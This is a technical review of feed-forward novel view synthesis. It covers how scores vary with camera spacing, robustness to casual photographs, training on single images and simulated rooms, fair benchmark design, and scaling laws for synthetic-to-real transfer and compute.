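Even within one dataset, scores depend heavily on how far apart the cameras are. *Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling* (2026) lists PSNR for LVSM, Jin and colleagues' transformer, at different angles between two input cameras.

| Angle | RealEstate10K | DL3DV |
|---|---|---|
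| 30° | 24.51 | 24.80 |
| 45° | 22.12 | 22.85 |
| 90° | 16.22 | 17.01 |
| 180° | 13.30 | 13.44 |

Increasing the angle from 30 to 90 degrees raised the squared error six- to sevenfold. At wide angles, much of the target view may not appear in either input. At equal angles, scores on the two datasets never differed by more than 0.8 dB, and they were slightly higher on DL3DV, which is usually considered harder. Much of DL3DV's reputation for difficulty may therefore come from its wider camera movement.

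Adding input images helps for the same reason. Nair and colleagues' network scored 30.02 dB on RealEstate10K with two views, 31.51 with four and 33.09 with eight. Some models need overlapping images more than others. When Cong and colleagues reconstructed ScanNet scenes from a few widely spaced frames, DUSt3R's points were 18 times as far from the true surfaces as when they used ten times as many frames. VGGT's points were four times as far. Models may therefore rank differently at different spacings.

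*MV2* (2026) introduces a driving dataset with views from cars, scooters and the air. It compares feed-forward networks with COLMAP, a standard structure-from-motion program that is a useful control because it relies on geometry and hasn't learned from images. Between car and scooter views, COLMAP's errors stayed low while the networks became noticeably less accurate. Between aerial and car views, all the networks made many errors of more than 100 pixels, but COLMAP remained stable. The images therefore contained enough information to match the views, and the networks failed to use it. However, COLMAP often fails when the photographs overlap too little.

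There is less evidence about the effect of resolution alone. Nair and colleagues trained a model on square RealEstate10K images and tested it on DL3DV images of 256 by 448 pixels. They attribute its lower accuracy on DL3DV partly to resolution. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues trained a second version of OVIE at 512 by 512 pixels and scored both versions at 256. The 512-pixel version's PSNR was equal or better, but its FID was about one point worse. They attribute this to training photographs that were smaller than 512 pixels and were enlarged, which adds no real detail.

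### Passers-by, changing exposure and mixed lighting

The usual photographic benchmarks show still scenes filmed by one camera in one session. Casual photographs of a place may show different people, weather and camera settings, and feed-forward models often merge these into ghostly figures and blotchy colours. Shaw, Moreau and colleagues (2026), in *WildAnySplat*, trained a network for such pictures. It builds on AnySplat, which predicts camera poses and splats from ordinary images in one pass. Training uses two networks:

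1. A teacher with fixed weights receives clean images and estimates their camera poses and depths.
2. A student receives disturbed versions of the same images. It predicts splats and learns to match the teacher's poses and depths.
3. For every pixel, the student also predicts the probability M that it shows a permanent part of the scene. Pixels with a low M count less in the loss and contribute less when the program merges splats from different images.
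4. The splats keep one standard set of colours. For each input image, the student predicts a correction that converts these colours to the ones in that picture.

The loss on the disturbed images is

loss = Σ M(p) |drawn(p) − input(p)|

summed over pixels p. On its own, this formula would reward the student for declaring everything temporary, so training also compares M with known masks wherever they exist. The colour correction is

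c′ = (I + ΔA)c + Δb

where c is the standard colour and I is the identity matrix. ΔA and Δb vary across a coarse 16-by-16 grid and with brightness, so the network can brighten the side of a room near a window without changing the rest. A penalty keeps both corrections small.

Pairs of clean and disturbed photographs of the same view are scarce, so the team made most of theirs. They pasted people, cars and other objects from COCO into clean images and randomly changed exposure, white balance, contrast and vignetting. Simple pasting left edges that were too easy for the network to detect, so they blurred the outlines, added noise and matched the colours to the background. For a second set, they started with real disturbed photographs. They fitted splats to each scene with WildGaussians, a slow per-scene method that ignores inconsistent regions, and used the renderings as pseudo-clean images.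 They also had a small number of real pairs.

The table shows PSNR with 12 input images on four sets of casual photographs.

| Test photographs | AnySplat | Best of three other models | WildAnySplat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealX3D | 16.84 | 17.59 | 19.56 |
| Phototourism | 14.17 | 15.75 | 15.32 |
| NeRF On-the-Go | 14.14 | 14.76 | 15.24 |
| RobustNeRF | 14.00 | 14.53 | 14.78 |

WildAnySplat improved on AnySplat by 2.7 dB on RealX3D and by 0.8 to 1.2 dB on the other datasets. Its training data included other scenes from RealX3D, which may explain some of the larger gain there. With only three images, it scored about 2 dB below another model, Off The Grid, on both NeRF On-the-Go and RobustNeRF. Three images provide little evidence about which objects are temporary. WildAnySplat differs from AnySplat in both its network and its training images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pasted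 objects contributed.

All the models score low. A PSNR of 15.24 dB means a typical pixel error of about 44 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Part of this error comes from small mistakes in the estimated camera poses, which shift the whole picture. Shaw and colleagues also point out that removing a ghost hardly affects an average over the whole image. Suppose a ghost covers 2 percent of a picture and has a mean squared error of 0.1, while the rest of the picture has an error of 0.032, or about 15 dB. Reducing the ghost's error to 0.032 would raise the picture's PSNR by only about 0.2 dB.

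WildAnySplat still has trouble when moving objects fill much of the view, because too little of the permanent scene remains to locate the cameras. Its smooth colour corrections can't reproduce extreme lighting changes or strong reflections. The student model may also copy errors from the WildGaussians renderings. Training on many real and synthetic datasets, with disturbances deliberately added, has reduced these problems but not solved them.

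### Learning from single photographs

Ramanana Rahary and colleagues avoided the shortage of multi-view photographs by training OVIE on 30 million separate pictures of objects, streets, rooms and other scenes. Each picture becomes a training example as follows:

1. MoGe-2, a network that estimates depth from one image, converts the pixels into points in space.
2. The program picks a random camera movement and projects the points into the new view. The result has holes wherever the original photograph shows nothing.
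3. OVIE receives the original photograph and the camera movement and has to draw the new view.
4. The program compares the result with the projected picture outside the holes.
5. A discriminator, trained to tell OVIE's pictures from the original photographs, pushes the model to fill the holes plausibly.

If I* is the projected picture, Î is OVIE's drawing and M is 1 outside the holes and 0 inside, the main term of the loss is

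loss = ‖M(Î − I*)‖² / ΣM

OVIE needs the depth network only during training. Its strengths are roughly the opposite of simulation's. The colours and contents of its training data come from photographs, but the geometry is estimated, so depth errors on mirrors and glass enter the data.

The team compared OVIE with models trained on pairs of real views from RealEstate10K. The strongest of these, VIVID, scored 20.5 dB on RealEstate10K against OVIE's 18.8. On DL3DV, which neither model was trained on, OVIE scored slightly higher, at 14.8 dB against 14.5, and its FID was clearly better, at 13.6 against 18.0.

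The diversity of the training images seems to have mattered less for pixel accuracy than Ramanana Rahary and colleagues imply when they credit it for their results. In their control runs, a version trained only on street views scored 18.2 dB on the property videos, just 0.6 dB below one trained on an equal number of mixed images, and the two tied on DL3DV. A version trained from scratch on RealEstate10K frames with the same kind of projected targets reached 19.05 dB on RealEstate10K and 15.00 dB on DL3DV, at least as good as the version trained on all 30 million images. The mixed images did improve FID.

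These runs all used the same procedure for choosing camera movements, and changing the content of the photographs made little difference to PSNR. VIVID's larger drop on DL3DV may therefore be due more to the camera paths in its training videos than to training only on houses. If so, a simulator's camera paths may deserve at least as much attention as the contents of its rooms. This explanation is only plausible, however, because VIVID and OVIE also differ in design.

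### Moving a camera path to another scene

Self-supervised models learn view synthesis from video without being given camera poses. One network encodes the camera position for each frame, and another uses these codes to draw frames. This removes the need for structure-from-motion, but it makes the usual test unreliable because the target image helps produce the code. A model may draw the target accurately without having learned how the camera moved.

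Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, proposed a stricter test. They extract the codes for a camera path from video A, use them to draw scene B, and check whether the camera moves through B in the same way:

similarity = d(cameras(A), cameras(Render[scene B, codes from A]))

Here d measures how well two paths agree, and VGGT estimates the cameras in both sets of frames. The measure needs a separate check of picture quality, because a model that ignored B and copied the frames of A would get a perfect score.

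Two earlier models, RayZer and RUST, failed this test, although some of their pictures looked reasonable. According to Mitchel and colleagues, the two models' camera codes describe how to blend the available frames into the target, so they don't work in another scene with different frames. The team's own model, XFactor, starts with only one context image, so it can't blend frames. It also trains on two versions of the same pair of frames, with complementary parts masked out. It takes the camera code from the first version and uses it to draw the second. The two versions share a camera movement but very few pixels, which makes it hard for the code to carry pieces of the picture.

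XFactor scored over five times as high as either earlier model on a measure that gives credit for direction errors below 20 degrees. An ablation on RealEstate10K supports the explanation, since the version with one context image scored 47.2 out of 100 on this measure, and giving both networks an additional view lowered the score to 7.2. Models that receive camera poses directly, as most in this report do, can't use this shortcut. All the models in this experiment trained on a mixture of four real datasets and were tested on other videos from the same four, so the results show transfer between scenes, but not to an unfamiliar kind of scene.

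### Comparing scores from different tests

Two tables by Nair and colleagues seem to show that LVSM performs better on DL3DV when trained on RealEstate10K, a dataset of property videos, than when trained on DL3DV itself. Its PSNR on DL3DV is 20.52 dB after training on RealEstate10K and 19.91 dB after training on DL3DV. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the squared error is 15 percent higher after training on DL3DV.

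But the two numbers come from different tests. For the 20.52 dB, the team gave the model two input views and had it draw six target views at 256 by 448 pixels. For the 19.91 dB, the model drew two target views at a resolution of 256. The team also copied the LVSM figures in that table from the original paper instead of running the model again. Different target views can be nearer to or farther from the inputs, and a different image shape shows a different part of the scene, so either could easily change PSNR by 0.6 dB. Within a single test, adding real DL3DV scenes to the training data raised LVSM's score on DL3DV, as expected.

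Peng and colleagues observe that papers reporting on the same dataset may use different scenes, frames or numbers of inputs, so their benchmark fixes the exact frames. In *DT-NVS*, Jang, Tremblay and Agapito (2025) list 20.8 dB for their single-image model and 18.0 dB for a competitor on the same collection of casual videos, but they caution that the competitor was tested on other scenes and at a higher resolution. Their own images measure 56 by 32 pixels and so contain very little fine detail that the model could render incorrectly.

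Rerunning every model doesn't remove all the differences in how they are tested. *Aligning Misaligned Benchmarks for Single-View Novel View Synthesis* (2026) retests earlier models on new splits, but some of these models accept only square images and need two inputs. For these, the researchers cropped each picture to its centre and supplied it twice. Cropping removes the edges, where new content usually appears as a camera turns, and two identical inputs provide no parallax.

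A model can also score lower on a new dataset because the scenes are harder. VIVID's score fell by 6.0 dB from RealEstate10K, its training dataset, to DL3DV. OVIE had trained on neither dataset, and its score fell by 4.0 dB between the same two tests. The DL3DV pairs have a median rotation of 5.6 degrees, compared with 2.1 on RealEstate10K, and the input shows less of each target. If the extra difficulty affects both models equally, only about 2 dB of VIVID's drop comes from leaving its training domain.

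Comparisons between models are fairer when the test pairs are sorted by overlap, which is how much of the target is visible in the input. Over all RealEstate10K pairs, VIVID was 1.7 dB ahead of OVIE, but OVIE was ahead by 0.4 dB on pairs with only 10 to 20 percent overlap. The overall average mostly reflects pairs with more overlap, which are easier and far more numerous.

In hidden areas, PSNR favours a blur over a sharp guess, and a short calculation gives the size of the penalty. Suppose a hidden pixel's true value x varies around a mean μ with variance s². Predicting the mean gives an expected squared error of s². A model that instead draws a plausible value y at random from the correct distribution has an error of

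E[(x − y)²] = E[(x − μ)²] + E[(y − μ)²] = 2s²

Even a perfect generative model therefore scores 3 dB lower than a perfect blur in these areas. Real tests show a similar effect. On wide-format videos, the generative model of Jang and colleagues had a slightly lower PSNR than a deterministic one (20.91 against 21.03 dB) but a better FID (31.8 against 39.4). When Ramanana Rahary and colleagues trained OVIE with squared error alone, it reached its highest PSNR on RealEstate10K, 19.6 dB, but its FID worsened from 7.1 to 62.1 because the whole picture was blurry.

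Using PSNR to score parts of a scene the model never saw could distort a comparison between simulated and real training. A model trained on photographs might fill a hidden wall with convincing shelves and score lower than a simulation-trained model that leaves it grey. *From Rays to Projections* scores the unseen pixels separately, which at least shows where two models differ. PSNR works reasonably well for the visible pixels, but FID or human judgements suit the unseen ones better.

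### A fair test of training on simulated scenes

A fair test would train the same model with the same compute on different sources and test every copy on the same photographs. It needs at least three sources: simulated scenes S, photographs B from one collection, and photographs C from the collection that also supplies the test scenes. If P(A→C) is the PSNR on C's test scenes after training on A, then

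P(C→C) − P(S→C) = [P(C→C) − P(B→C)] + [P(B→C) − P(S→C)]

The first bracket is the drop in performance from training on photographs of other places. The second is the further drop from training on simulation instead. Without B, both drops would appear to come from simulation. The second bracket can be negative if the simulator covers C's scenes and cameras better than B does.

All the copies should start from the same weights, so that if any part was pretrained on photographs, every copy has the same prior exposure to real images. They should also train for the same number of steps, at the same resolution, on equal numbers of scenes and views. A separate run could use the simulator's much larger supply of scenes. The researchers should choose the settings using photographs from a fourth collection, so that they don't tune the simulator to the test.

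In one run, the simulated cameras should follow the paths and lens settings in B, much as Noguchi and colleagues copied those of ScanNet++. The second bracket then mainly measures differences in appearance, content and pose accuracy. A second run with the simulator's usual cameras would show how much the camera paths add.

For testing, the researchers should fix the exact input and target frames in advance and estimate all camera poses with the same program. They should report results by overlap, with separate scores for visible and hidden areas, and repeat the training with different random seeds to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

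Simulation provides exact depth labels, which can help a model regardless of how the simulated pictures look. One model should therefore train on the simulated copy with these labels and another without them. Training without them may require a more stable network than GS-LRM, whose training on MegaSynth's random rooms broke down when Jiang and colleagues removed the depth term.

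## How much data and compute real environments require

Simulated rooms are easy to generate in large numbers, so a model that does badly on photographs after training on 700,000 simulated rooms might do well after training on 70 million. That depends on how its error on photographs falls as the training set grows. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, formulas they fit to the results of training similar models with different amounts of data or computation.

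### A scaling law with a floor

Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, proposed a law for networks that train first on synthetic images and then on real ones. Most of the team worked at Preferred Networks, the company that later developed T3lescope. In its simple form, the law is

test error ≈ D n^(−α) + C

Here n is the number of synthetic images the network trains on, and the network is tested on real ones. D is the size of the error that more synthetic images can remove, and α sets how quickly that error falls as n grows. C is the transfer gap, the error that remains no matter how large n is.

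If D = 1, α = 0.3 and C = 0.2, the error is 0.326 with 1,000 images, 0.263 with 10,000 and 0.232 with 100,000. Each tenfold increase in images roughly halves the part of the error above 0.2, but the total never falls below 0.2. Reaching 0.21 would take about 4.6 million images, and reaching 0.201 would take 10 billion. If a task requires an error of 0.15, no number of images is enough, and the engineers have to change the renderer. Mikami and colleagues suggest using the law to decide between generating more images and changing the renderer, because several smaller training runs are enough to estimate α and C.

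The fuller form includes s, the number of real images used for fine-tuning:

L(n, s) = δ(γ + n^(−α)) s^(−β)

L is the test error, β is the rate at which real images reduce it, and δ and γ are constants. For a fixed s, the equation becomes the simple law with D = δs^(−β) and C = δγs^(−β). The transfer gap therefore shrinks as real images are added. If β were also 0.3, ten times as many real images would halve every error in the example and lower the floor from 0.2 to 0.1. With the original number of real images, going from 100,000 synthetic images to an unlimited number would only reduce the error from 0.232 to 0.2.

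Mikami and colleagues chose this form after preliminary experiments in which adding synthetic images eventually stopped helping, while adding real ones kept reducing the error at a steady rate. They also proved an upper bound of the same form for the simplified case of a two-layer network that learns one function and then a related one. The two effects multiply because fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Earlier theory assumed that part of the network stays frozen, in which case the two errors add and real images can't remove the error left by pre-training.

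The formula gives an infinite error at s = 0, so it doesn't apply to a model that never trains on real images. This limits its use for predicting how a Generative Query Network trained only on simulated rooms would handle photographs.

### Rendered rooms and real test images

The team rendered rooms with random textures on the walls and floor, random lights and random camera positions. Each image showed about ten objects drawn from 172 3D models. They trained convolutional networks on these images to do tasks such as detecting objects or estimating which way surfaces face. They then fine-tuned the networks on 1 percent of each of three photo collections, or about 12,000, 1,000 and 200 images. The final tasks were classifying images, detecting objects and labelling every pixel.

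The law closely fitted most combinations of tasks for training sets of 1,000 to 64,000 synthetic images. It also held when the team extended two of the combinations to 1.28 million images. The whole study took about 1,700 GPU-days, including 200 for rendering. The fits couldn't reliably separate D from α, so the team set D to 0.48 throughout. The estimates of α and C for individual cases are therefore less certain than the close fits suggest.

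Larger networks had smaller transfer gaps. Making the images more varied had mixed effects. Showing several objects instead of one, and randomising the lights and backgrounds, lowered C but also lowered α, so the networks needed more images to benefit. Adding textures to the objects raised C. Mikami and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to recognise the objects by their textures instead of their shapes. That explanation wouldn't apply to view synthesis, where a model has to reproduce textures.

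Because of the trade-off between α and C, the generator that does better in a small trial may do worse with more data. Suppose D is 1 for two generators, a narrow one with α = 0.4 and C = 0.25 and a broad one with α = 0.3 and C = 0.2. With 1,000 images, the narrow generator has the lower error, 0.313 against 0.326. With 10,000 images, the broad one has the lower error, 0.263 against 0.275, and the gap keeps growing as more images are added.

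### Later tests of the law

*Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases* (2024) applies the simple form of the law to networks that learn from simulated materials and then predict properties measured in the laboratory. It states that more varied images increased α in the 2021 study by Mikami and colleagues, who themselves report slower convergence.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a related law to text. It adds the condition that, without fine-tuning, the error should follow a power law plus a transfer gap. At least for language, this covers the case s = 0, which the 2021 formula does not. For vision, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) also found that the error falls toward a minimum as a power law in the amount of pre-training data.

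The most useful of these studies for view synthesis may be one on drum recordings. *Analyzing and reducing the synthetic-to-real transfer gap in Music Information Retrieval* (2024) points out that the floor of such a curve combines the transfer gap with error that no training data could remove. The researchers kept the test recordings the same and changed only the synthetic training data, so that differences between the floors reflected the transfer gap.

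View synthesis needs the same precaution, because even a perfectly trained model can't determine what is behind a closed door. The fitted error floor, C, would include error from such hidden areas. Comparing the floors reached by training on simulated rooms and on photographs, using the same test photographs, would largely cancel that error out.

None of these studies repeats Mikami and colleagues' 2021 experiment on rendered images with newer networks. That experiment didn't test transformers, depth estimation, or view synthesis. The closest later evidence comes from *D³-Predictor*, in which a depth network's performance plateaued early and extra renderings barely improved it.

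### Extrapolating from random rooms

For view synthesis, results from training on simulated rooms are available for two training-set sizes. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of MegaSynth rooms used to train GS-LRM from 100,000 to 700,000, its PSNR on Hypersim rose from 20.72 to 21.07 dB. The same network trained on 6,723 photographed scenes scored 23.89 dB.

On a plot of PSNR against the logarithm of the number of rooms, a straight line through the two points rises by 0.41 dB for every tenfold increase in rooms. At that rate, closing the remaining 2.82 dB would take 6.8 more tenfold increases, or about 4.5 trillion rooms. The team generated 700,000 rooms in three days, so generating 4.5 trillion at the same speed would take about 53,000 years.

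Two points prove nothing about the true curve, however. A straight line on this plot is equivalent to assuming that the transfer gap is zero. If the squared error follows Dn^(−α) with no floor, then

PSNR = constant + 10α log₁₀ n

and the measured slope gives α ≈ 0.04. The same two scores also fit a curve with α ≈ 0.3 and a floor of 0.0070 in squared error. That curve levels off at about 21.5 dB and never reaches 23.89, even with infinitely many rooms. The law has three unknowns, so two measurements can't distinguish between these cases.

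Small measurement errors can also change the estimate greatly. Kim and colleagues trained groups of view synthesis models that they regard as equivalent, but scores within a group varied by up to 0.1 dB in either direction with eight context images, and by up to 0.2 dB with two. If both MegaSynth scores were off by 0.1 dB in opposite directions, the straight-line estimate could be anywhere from 10 billion to 2 × 10²² rooms. In another comparison, Jiang and colleagues list 21.50 dB for a model trained only on MegaSynth. Longer training may explain the difference. Starting from that score reduces the estimate from 4.5 trillion rooms to about 400 billion.

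After fine-tuning on photographs, the extra rooms raised PSNR from 25.12 to 25.46 dB. This gain of 0.34 dB is almost the same as the 0.35 dB gain before fine-tuning. A multiplicative law like that of Mikami and colleagues would predict this, since multiplying the error by a constant factor always changes PSNR by the same number of decibels. However, this is only one comparison, and Hypersim is itself rendered.

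### More random objects, and longer training

Xie and colleagues tested larger amounts of data using Zeroverse's random objects. The table gives PSNR on Google Scanned Objects at 256 pixels for a 300-million-parameter network. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Training steps | 400,000 objects | 1.6 million objects | 8 million objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 30.78 | – | – |
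| 160,000 | 31.47 | 31.15 | 31.08 |
| 240,000 | 31.11 | – | 31.51 |

With 160,000 training steps, using 8 million objects instead of 400,000 didn't help and may have slightly hurt. With 240,000 steps, the network overfitted to the smaller set, and the larger set improved the score by 0.4 dB. But the best result with 8 million objects was only 0.04 dB above the best with 400,000. Larger networks, with 700 million and 1 billion parameters, did worse, scoring 30.19 and 30.34 dB after 80,000 steps. Xie and colleagues had lowered the learning rate to keep them stable, so the networks may not have finished learning.

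The team calls the results mixed and suspects that a larger network would benefit from 8 million objects if trained for long enough, which is plausible but untested. A similar limit appeared with human-made objects, where training on a random 200,000 from Objaverse lowered the score by only 0.1 dB. Single objects may not require more examples than that. Rooms are more complicated, so these results don't rule out larger gains from more rooms.

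Building and rendering the 8 million objects took 88 hours on 38,400 processor cores, or about 25 minutes of core time per object. Almost all of that time went into drawing the 32 views, and only 5 percent into building the shapes. More elaborate shapes would therefore add little time unless they also slowed the rendering. Xie and colleagues still consider this cheap compared with training on graphics processors.

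### How error falls with more real scenes

Experiments with photographs cover a wider range of dataset sizes. In *The Less You Depend, The More You Learn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models on parts of RealEstate10K and tested them all on the same held-out scenes. MVSplat outputs splats and has built-in camera geometry. LVSM, the transformer of Jin and colleagues, receives camera poses but has few built-in rules. Wang and Li's team also trained their own model, UP-LVSM, which learns its own camera codes from the images and trains without poses. The table shows PSNR in decibels.

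| Training scenes | MVSplat | LVSM | UP-LVSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 | 25.24 | 25.67 | 21.03 |
| 4,121 | 26.06 | 26.52 | 23.97 |
| 16,449 | 26.38 | 27.11 | 26.90 |
| 66,033 | 26.45 | 27.60 | 28.82 |

The last fourfold increase in data added 0.07 dB for MVSplat, 0.49 dB for LVSM and 1.92 dB for UP-LVSM. UP-LVSM has an advantage in this test because it takes its camera code from the target image. After it was fine-tuned on 1,202 posed scenes and given ordinary camera poses instead, it still scored 28.41 dB.

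All three models trained on the same photographs, so MVSplat's flat curve comes from the model and not from a lack of useful data. GS-LRM also outputs splats, so its small gain from 600,000 extra rooms in the MegaSynth experiment could be due to the rooms, the model or both. Repeating the experiment with a model like LVSM would help separate the effects of the rooms and the model.

On the more varied scenes of DL3DV, the curves had not started to flatten. LVSM rose from 16.61 dB with about 600 training scenes to 17.82 with 2,500 and 19.14 with 10,000. At that rate, another fourfold increase would add about 1.3 dB, but DL3DV has no more scenes.

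A larger dataset can sometimes make up for less similar subject matter. On ACID's coastlines, UP-LVSM scored 27.21 dB after training on 13,000 ACID scenes and 27.33 dB after training on the 66,000 property scenes of RealEstate10K. Nair and colleagues noted that these two datasets have similar camera views, so a larger dataset may not compensate in the same way for places filmed differently.

These experiments add new scenes and new images at the same time. *Scalable Adaptation of 3D Geometric Foundation Models via Weak Supervision* (2026) separates the two for a network that recovers 3D shape from video. The researchers increased the number of different videos from 100 to 2,000 but kept the number of training steps and samples fixed, so they took fewer samples from each video. The distance between the predicted and true surfaces fell steadily on two real datasets that the network had not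 trained on. New places therefore helped more than extra views of the same places. This is one reason to count scenes instead of images, although it doesn't show that all scenes are equally valuable.

### Learning from ordinary video

In the largest test, *RayDer* (Prestel, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) trained a view synthesis transformer on SpatialVid, a collection of about 2.7 million clips of ordinary video. Many of the clips show moving people or vehicles, which normally disrupt this kind of training. For each frame, the model therefore produces a camera pose and a separate code for whatever has moved. The program often deletes the second code during training, so the model also learns to draw the scene without it.

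The team trained four sizes of the model, from 59 to 743 million parameters, on 1, 10 and 100 percent of the clips. They then tested the models on photographic datasets absent from the training set. The results follow a law with terms for both compute and data:

error = L∞ + (A K^(−a) + B N^(−b))^c

K is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, N is the number of videos, and the other letters are constants that the team fitted to its results. L∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute and video, partly because some areas are hidden in all the context images. Because the compute and video terms are added, increasing only compute or only video eventually stops helping. With 1 percent of the videos, all four models reached about the same limit, and the larger ones then began to overfit.

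Prestel and colleagues also compared SpatialVid with a mixture of 247,000 videos of still scenes from RealEstate10K, DL3DV and a collection of objects. After the same number of training steps, the largest model scored 29.38 dB on RealEstate10K with SpatialVid and 28.68 dB with the mixture, even though the mixture included other videos from that dataset. Combining the two sources gave 29.42 dB, only 0.04 dB more than SpatialVid alone.

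This law describes training on real video and testing on other real images, so its floor doesn't include a synthetic-to-real gap. Training on simulated data might produce a curve with a different slope and a higher floor.

The study also shows that estimating camera poses for real video can take a lot of computation. Estimating them for SpatialVid took about 69,000 GPU hours, while training a medium-sized RayDer took 1,200. An LVSM trained with the estimated poses scored 2.9 dB lower than that RayDer, which needed none. A simulator avoids this computation, but that is less of an advantage if models can learn from video without poses.

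### What ten times the compute buys

Kim and colleagues introduced SVSM, a variant of LVSM that needs about a third of the compute to reach the same quality. This is partly because SVSM encodes the context images once and reuses the result for every view it draws, whereas LVSM processes them again each time. With two context images and six target views per scene, the main part of the training compute is proportional to 6 × (2 + 1) = 18 for LVSM and to 2 + 6 = 8 for SVSM.

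They trained many models of different sizes on RealEstate10K, using between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ operations, and found the best model for each budget. For SVSM, the best size and number of training samples grow as

model size ∝ compute^0.52, training samples ∝ compute^0.47

The best use of ten times the compute is to train a model 3.3 times as large on 3 times as many samples. For LVSM, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.65 and the optimal number of samples as compute to the power 0.33, so a larger share of added compute should go into model size.

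The gains in image quality from added compute shrink as the models improve. SVSM's LPIPS falls as compute^(−0.22) while it is above 0.14, so ten times the compute reduces it by about 40 percent. Below 0.14, the exponent is −0.12 and the same increase reduces LPIPS by 24 percent, for example from 0.14 to 0.106. Halving LPIPS in that range would take more than 300 times the compute.

Kim and colleagues then trained larger models with almost 10²¹ operations. The best reached 30.01 dB on RealEstate10K, compared with 29.67 dB for the original LVSM, which had used about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. The largest RayDer model used about 6 × 10²¹ operations at 256 pixels, based on the compute per training example that Prestel and colleagues list. At their reported speed, this would take 128 graphics processors less than two days, so compute is probably not the main obstacle at this scale.

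Kim and colleagues trained and tested each model on scenes from the same dataset, so these compute laws do not measure transfer. The "training samples" in their formula include repeated uses of the same scenes. The 30.01 dB model trained for 170,000 steps with 256 scenes per step. RealEstate10K has about 66,000 training scenes, so the model used each one about 650 times, with different frames.

The team saw no overfitting, perhaps because each clip offers many combinations of frames. They still expect much larger models to need more diverse scenes with known poses. The exponent of 0.47 is for estimating how many samples to use, not how many different places they should show, so it would be a mistake to apply it to new rooms.

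A plateau can also come from how a model handles cameras, though it could easily be mistaken for a problem with the training data. With four context images from DL3DV, SVSM at first stopped improving much earlier than LVSM. Adding the pairwise camera description of Li, Yi and colleagues restored steady improvement, and in a smaller comparison it raised PSNR from 23.50 to 24.62 dB.

### Why fixed-size codes scale worse

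The Generative Query Network compresses any number of images into a code of fixed size. Kim and colleagues tested fixed-size codes in modern transformers, using eight context views of Objaverse objects. Both models with such a code improved much more slowly as compute increased than the models without one.

The likely reason is the amount of information the code has to hold. The standard SVSM keeps a token for every patch, so its representation grows with each image. With 16-pixel patches, a 256-pixel image gives 256 tokens, and eight images give 2,048. A fixed-size code has to fit all the images into the same space. The encoder also doesn't receive the requested view as input, so it can't discard the details that view won't need. More training can only improve how the model uses the available space.

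Fixed codes do have a practical advantage, since adding context images doesn't slow down drawing a view. But the experiment used rendered objects, and a furnished room contains far more detail than one object, so their disadvantage is probably greater for rooms. A larger GQN trained on photographs might therefore have reached this limit before it ran out of data.

### How many scenes there are

The table lists the approximate sizes of some common collections.

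| Collection | Images | Number of scenes | What counts as one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL3DV | Photographs | 10,000 | A filmed place |
| ACID | Photographs | 13,000 | An aerial clip |
| RealEstate10K | Photographs | Over 70,000 | A property-video clip |
| SpatialVid | Photographs | 2.7 million | A clip, often with movement |
| 3D-FRONT | Renderings | 6,000 | A designed interior |
| Aria Synthetic Environments | Renderings | 100,000 | A furnished interior |
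| MegaSynth | Renderings | 700,000 | A room of random shapes |
| Kubric | Renderings | 1 million | Object models in random positions |
| GQN rooms, ring camera | Renderings | 2 million | A square room with up to three objects |
| Zeroverse | Renderings | 8 million | A single random object |

Simulated collections of still scenes are far larger than photographed ones, but this advantage mostly disappears once models can learn from ordinary video. SpatialVid has almost four times as many clips as MegaSynth has rooms, although the clips lack exact depths and their camera poses are only estimates.

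### Why rare combinations make coverage expensive

To cover real environments, a model needs training data varied enough that a new place rarely contains anything entirely unfamiliar. Common features are easy to cover, but combinations of uncommon ones are not, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly as features are added.

Suppose there are 200 unusual features that a room can have, such as a mirrored wall or a fish tank. Each occurs in one room in 100, independently of the others. A few thousand rooms would then include plenty of examples of every feature. Any particular set of three, however, occurs together in only one room in a million. The chance that N random rooms contain no example of a combination with probability p is

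(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The chance that a dataset has no example of a given set of three features is 94 percent with 66,000 rooms, 50 percent with 700,000 and 7 percent with 2.7 million. Each set is rare, but there are over 1.3 million of them, so about a third of all rooms would contain at least one. For a given set of four, the chance of having no example is 97 percent even with 2.7 million rooms, though about one room in seven would contain at least one set of four. Each additional feature multiplies the number of rooms needed by 100.

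Real features aren't independent, so fewer combinations are likely. A model that has learned the parts separately may also handle a new combination, as the Generative Query Network often did with red spheres. Matching surfaces is mostly a local task, so a model may be able to render a fish tank beside a piano without having seen the two together. But a fish tank in front of a mirror creates reflections that neither object creates alone, so the model might need examples of both together.

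A simulator can include rare features more often than they occur in real rooms. If each feature appeared in one room in ten, a given set of three would occur together once in 1,000 rooms instead of once in a million. MegaSynth's generator already increases the frequency of glass and polished surfaces. But this also changes the model's prior, so a model trained on such rooms might predict too many mirrors when filling in a hidden corner.

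### Why the number of scenes is a poor measure

Collections of the same size can differ greatly in variety. ReCamMaster's 13,600 scenes use only 40 environments, and the GQN's 2 million ring-camera rooms contain at most 1,785 combinations of walls, floor and object shapes. Kubric has more scenes than MegaSynth but improved GS-LRM much less when added to its training data.

In the scaling law, more scenes from the same generator reduce Dn^(−α) but leave C unchanged. Lowering C requires a different generator, a better model or more real images for fine-tuning. For example, adding 200 houses with several rooms helped with T3lescope's missing walls, whereas adding more single rooms probably would not have.

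Mikami and colleagues tried to measure variety directly. They passed each synthetic dataset through a network trained on photographs and calculated an entropy-based score from how its responses varied. The score tracked the changes they had made to objects, lights and backgrounds. However, it is calculated only from the synthetic images, so a generator could produce a wide range of scenes that still don't resemble most real kitchens.

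Testing on real places remains the most direct way to find such gaps, and the tests have to include unusual places as well as typical ones. Average PSNR can hide a failure in a few rooms, just as it can hide a ghostly figure in a small part of one picture. Once researchers know about a failure, they can use a simulator to produce thousands of examples of it. Ordinary video includes problems that nobody has thought to simulate, but only as often as people film them.
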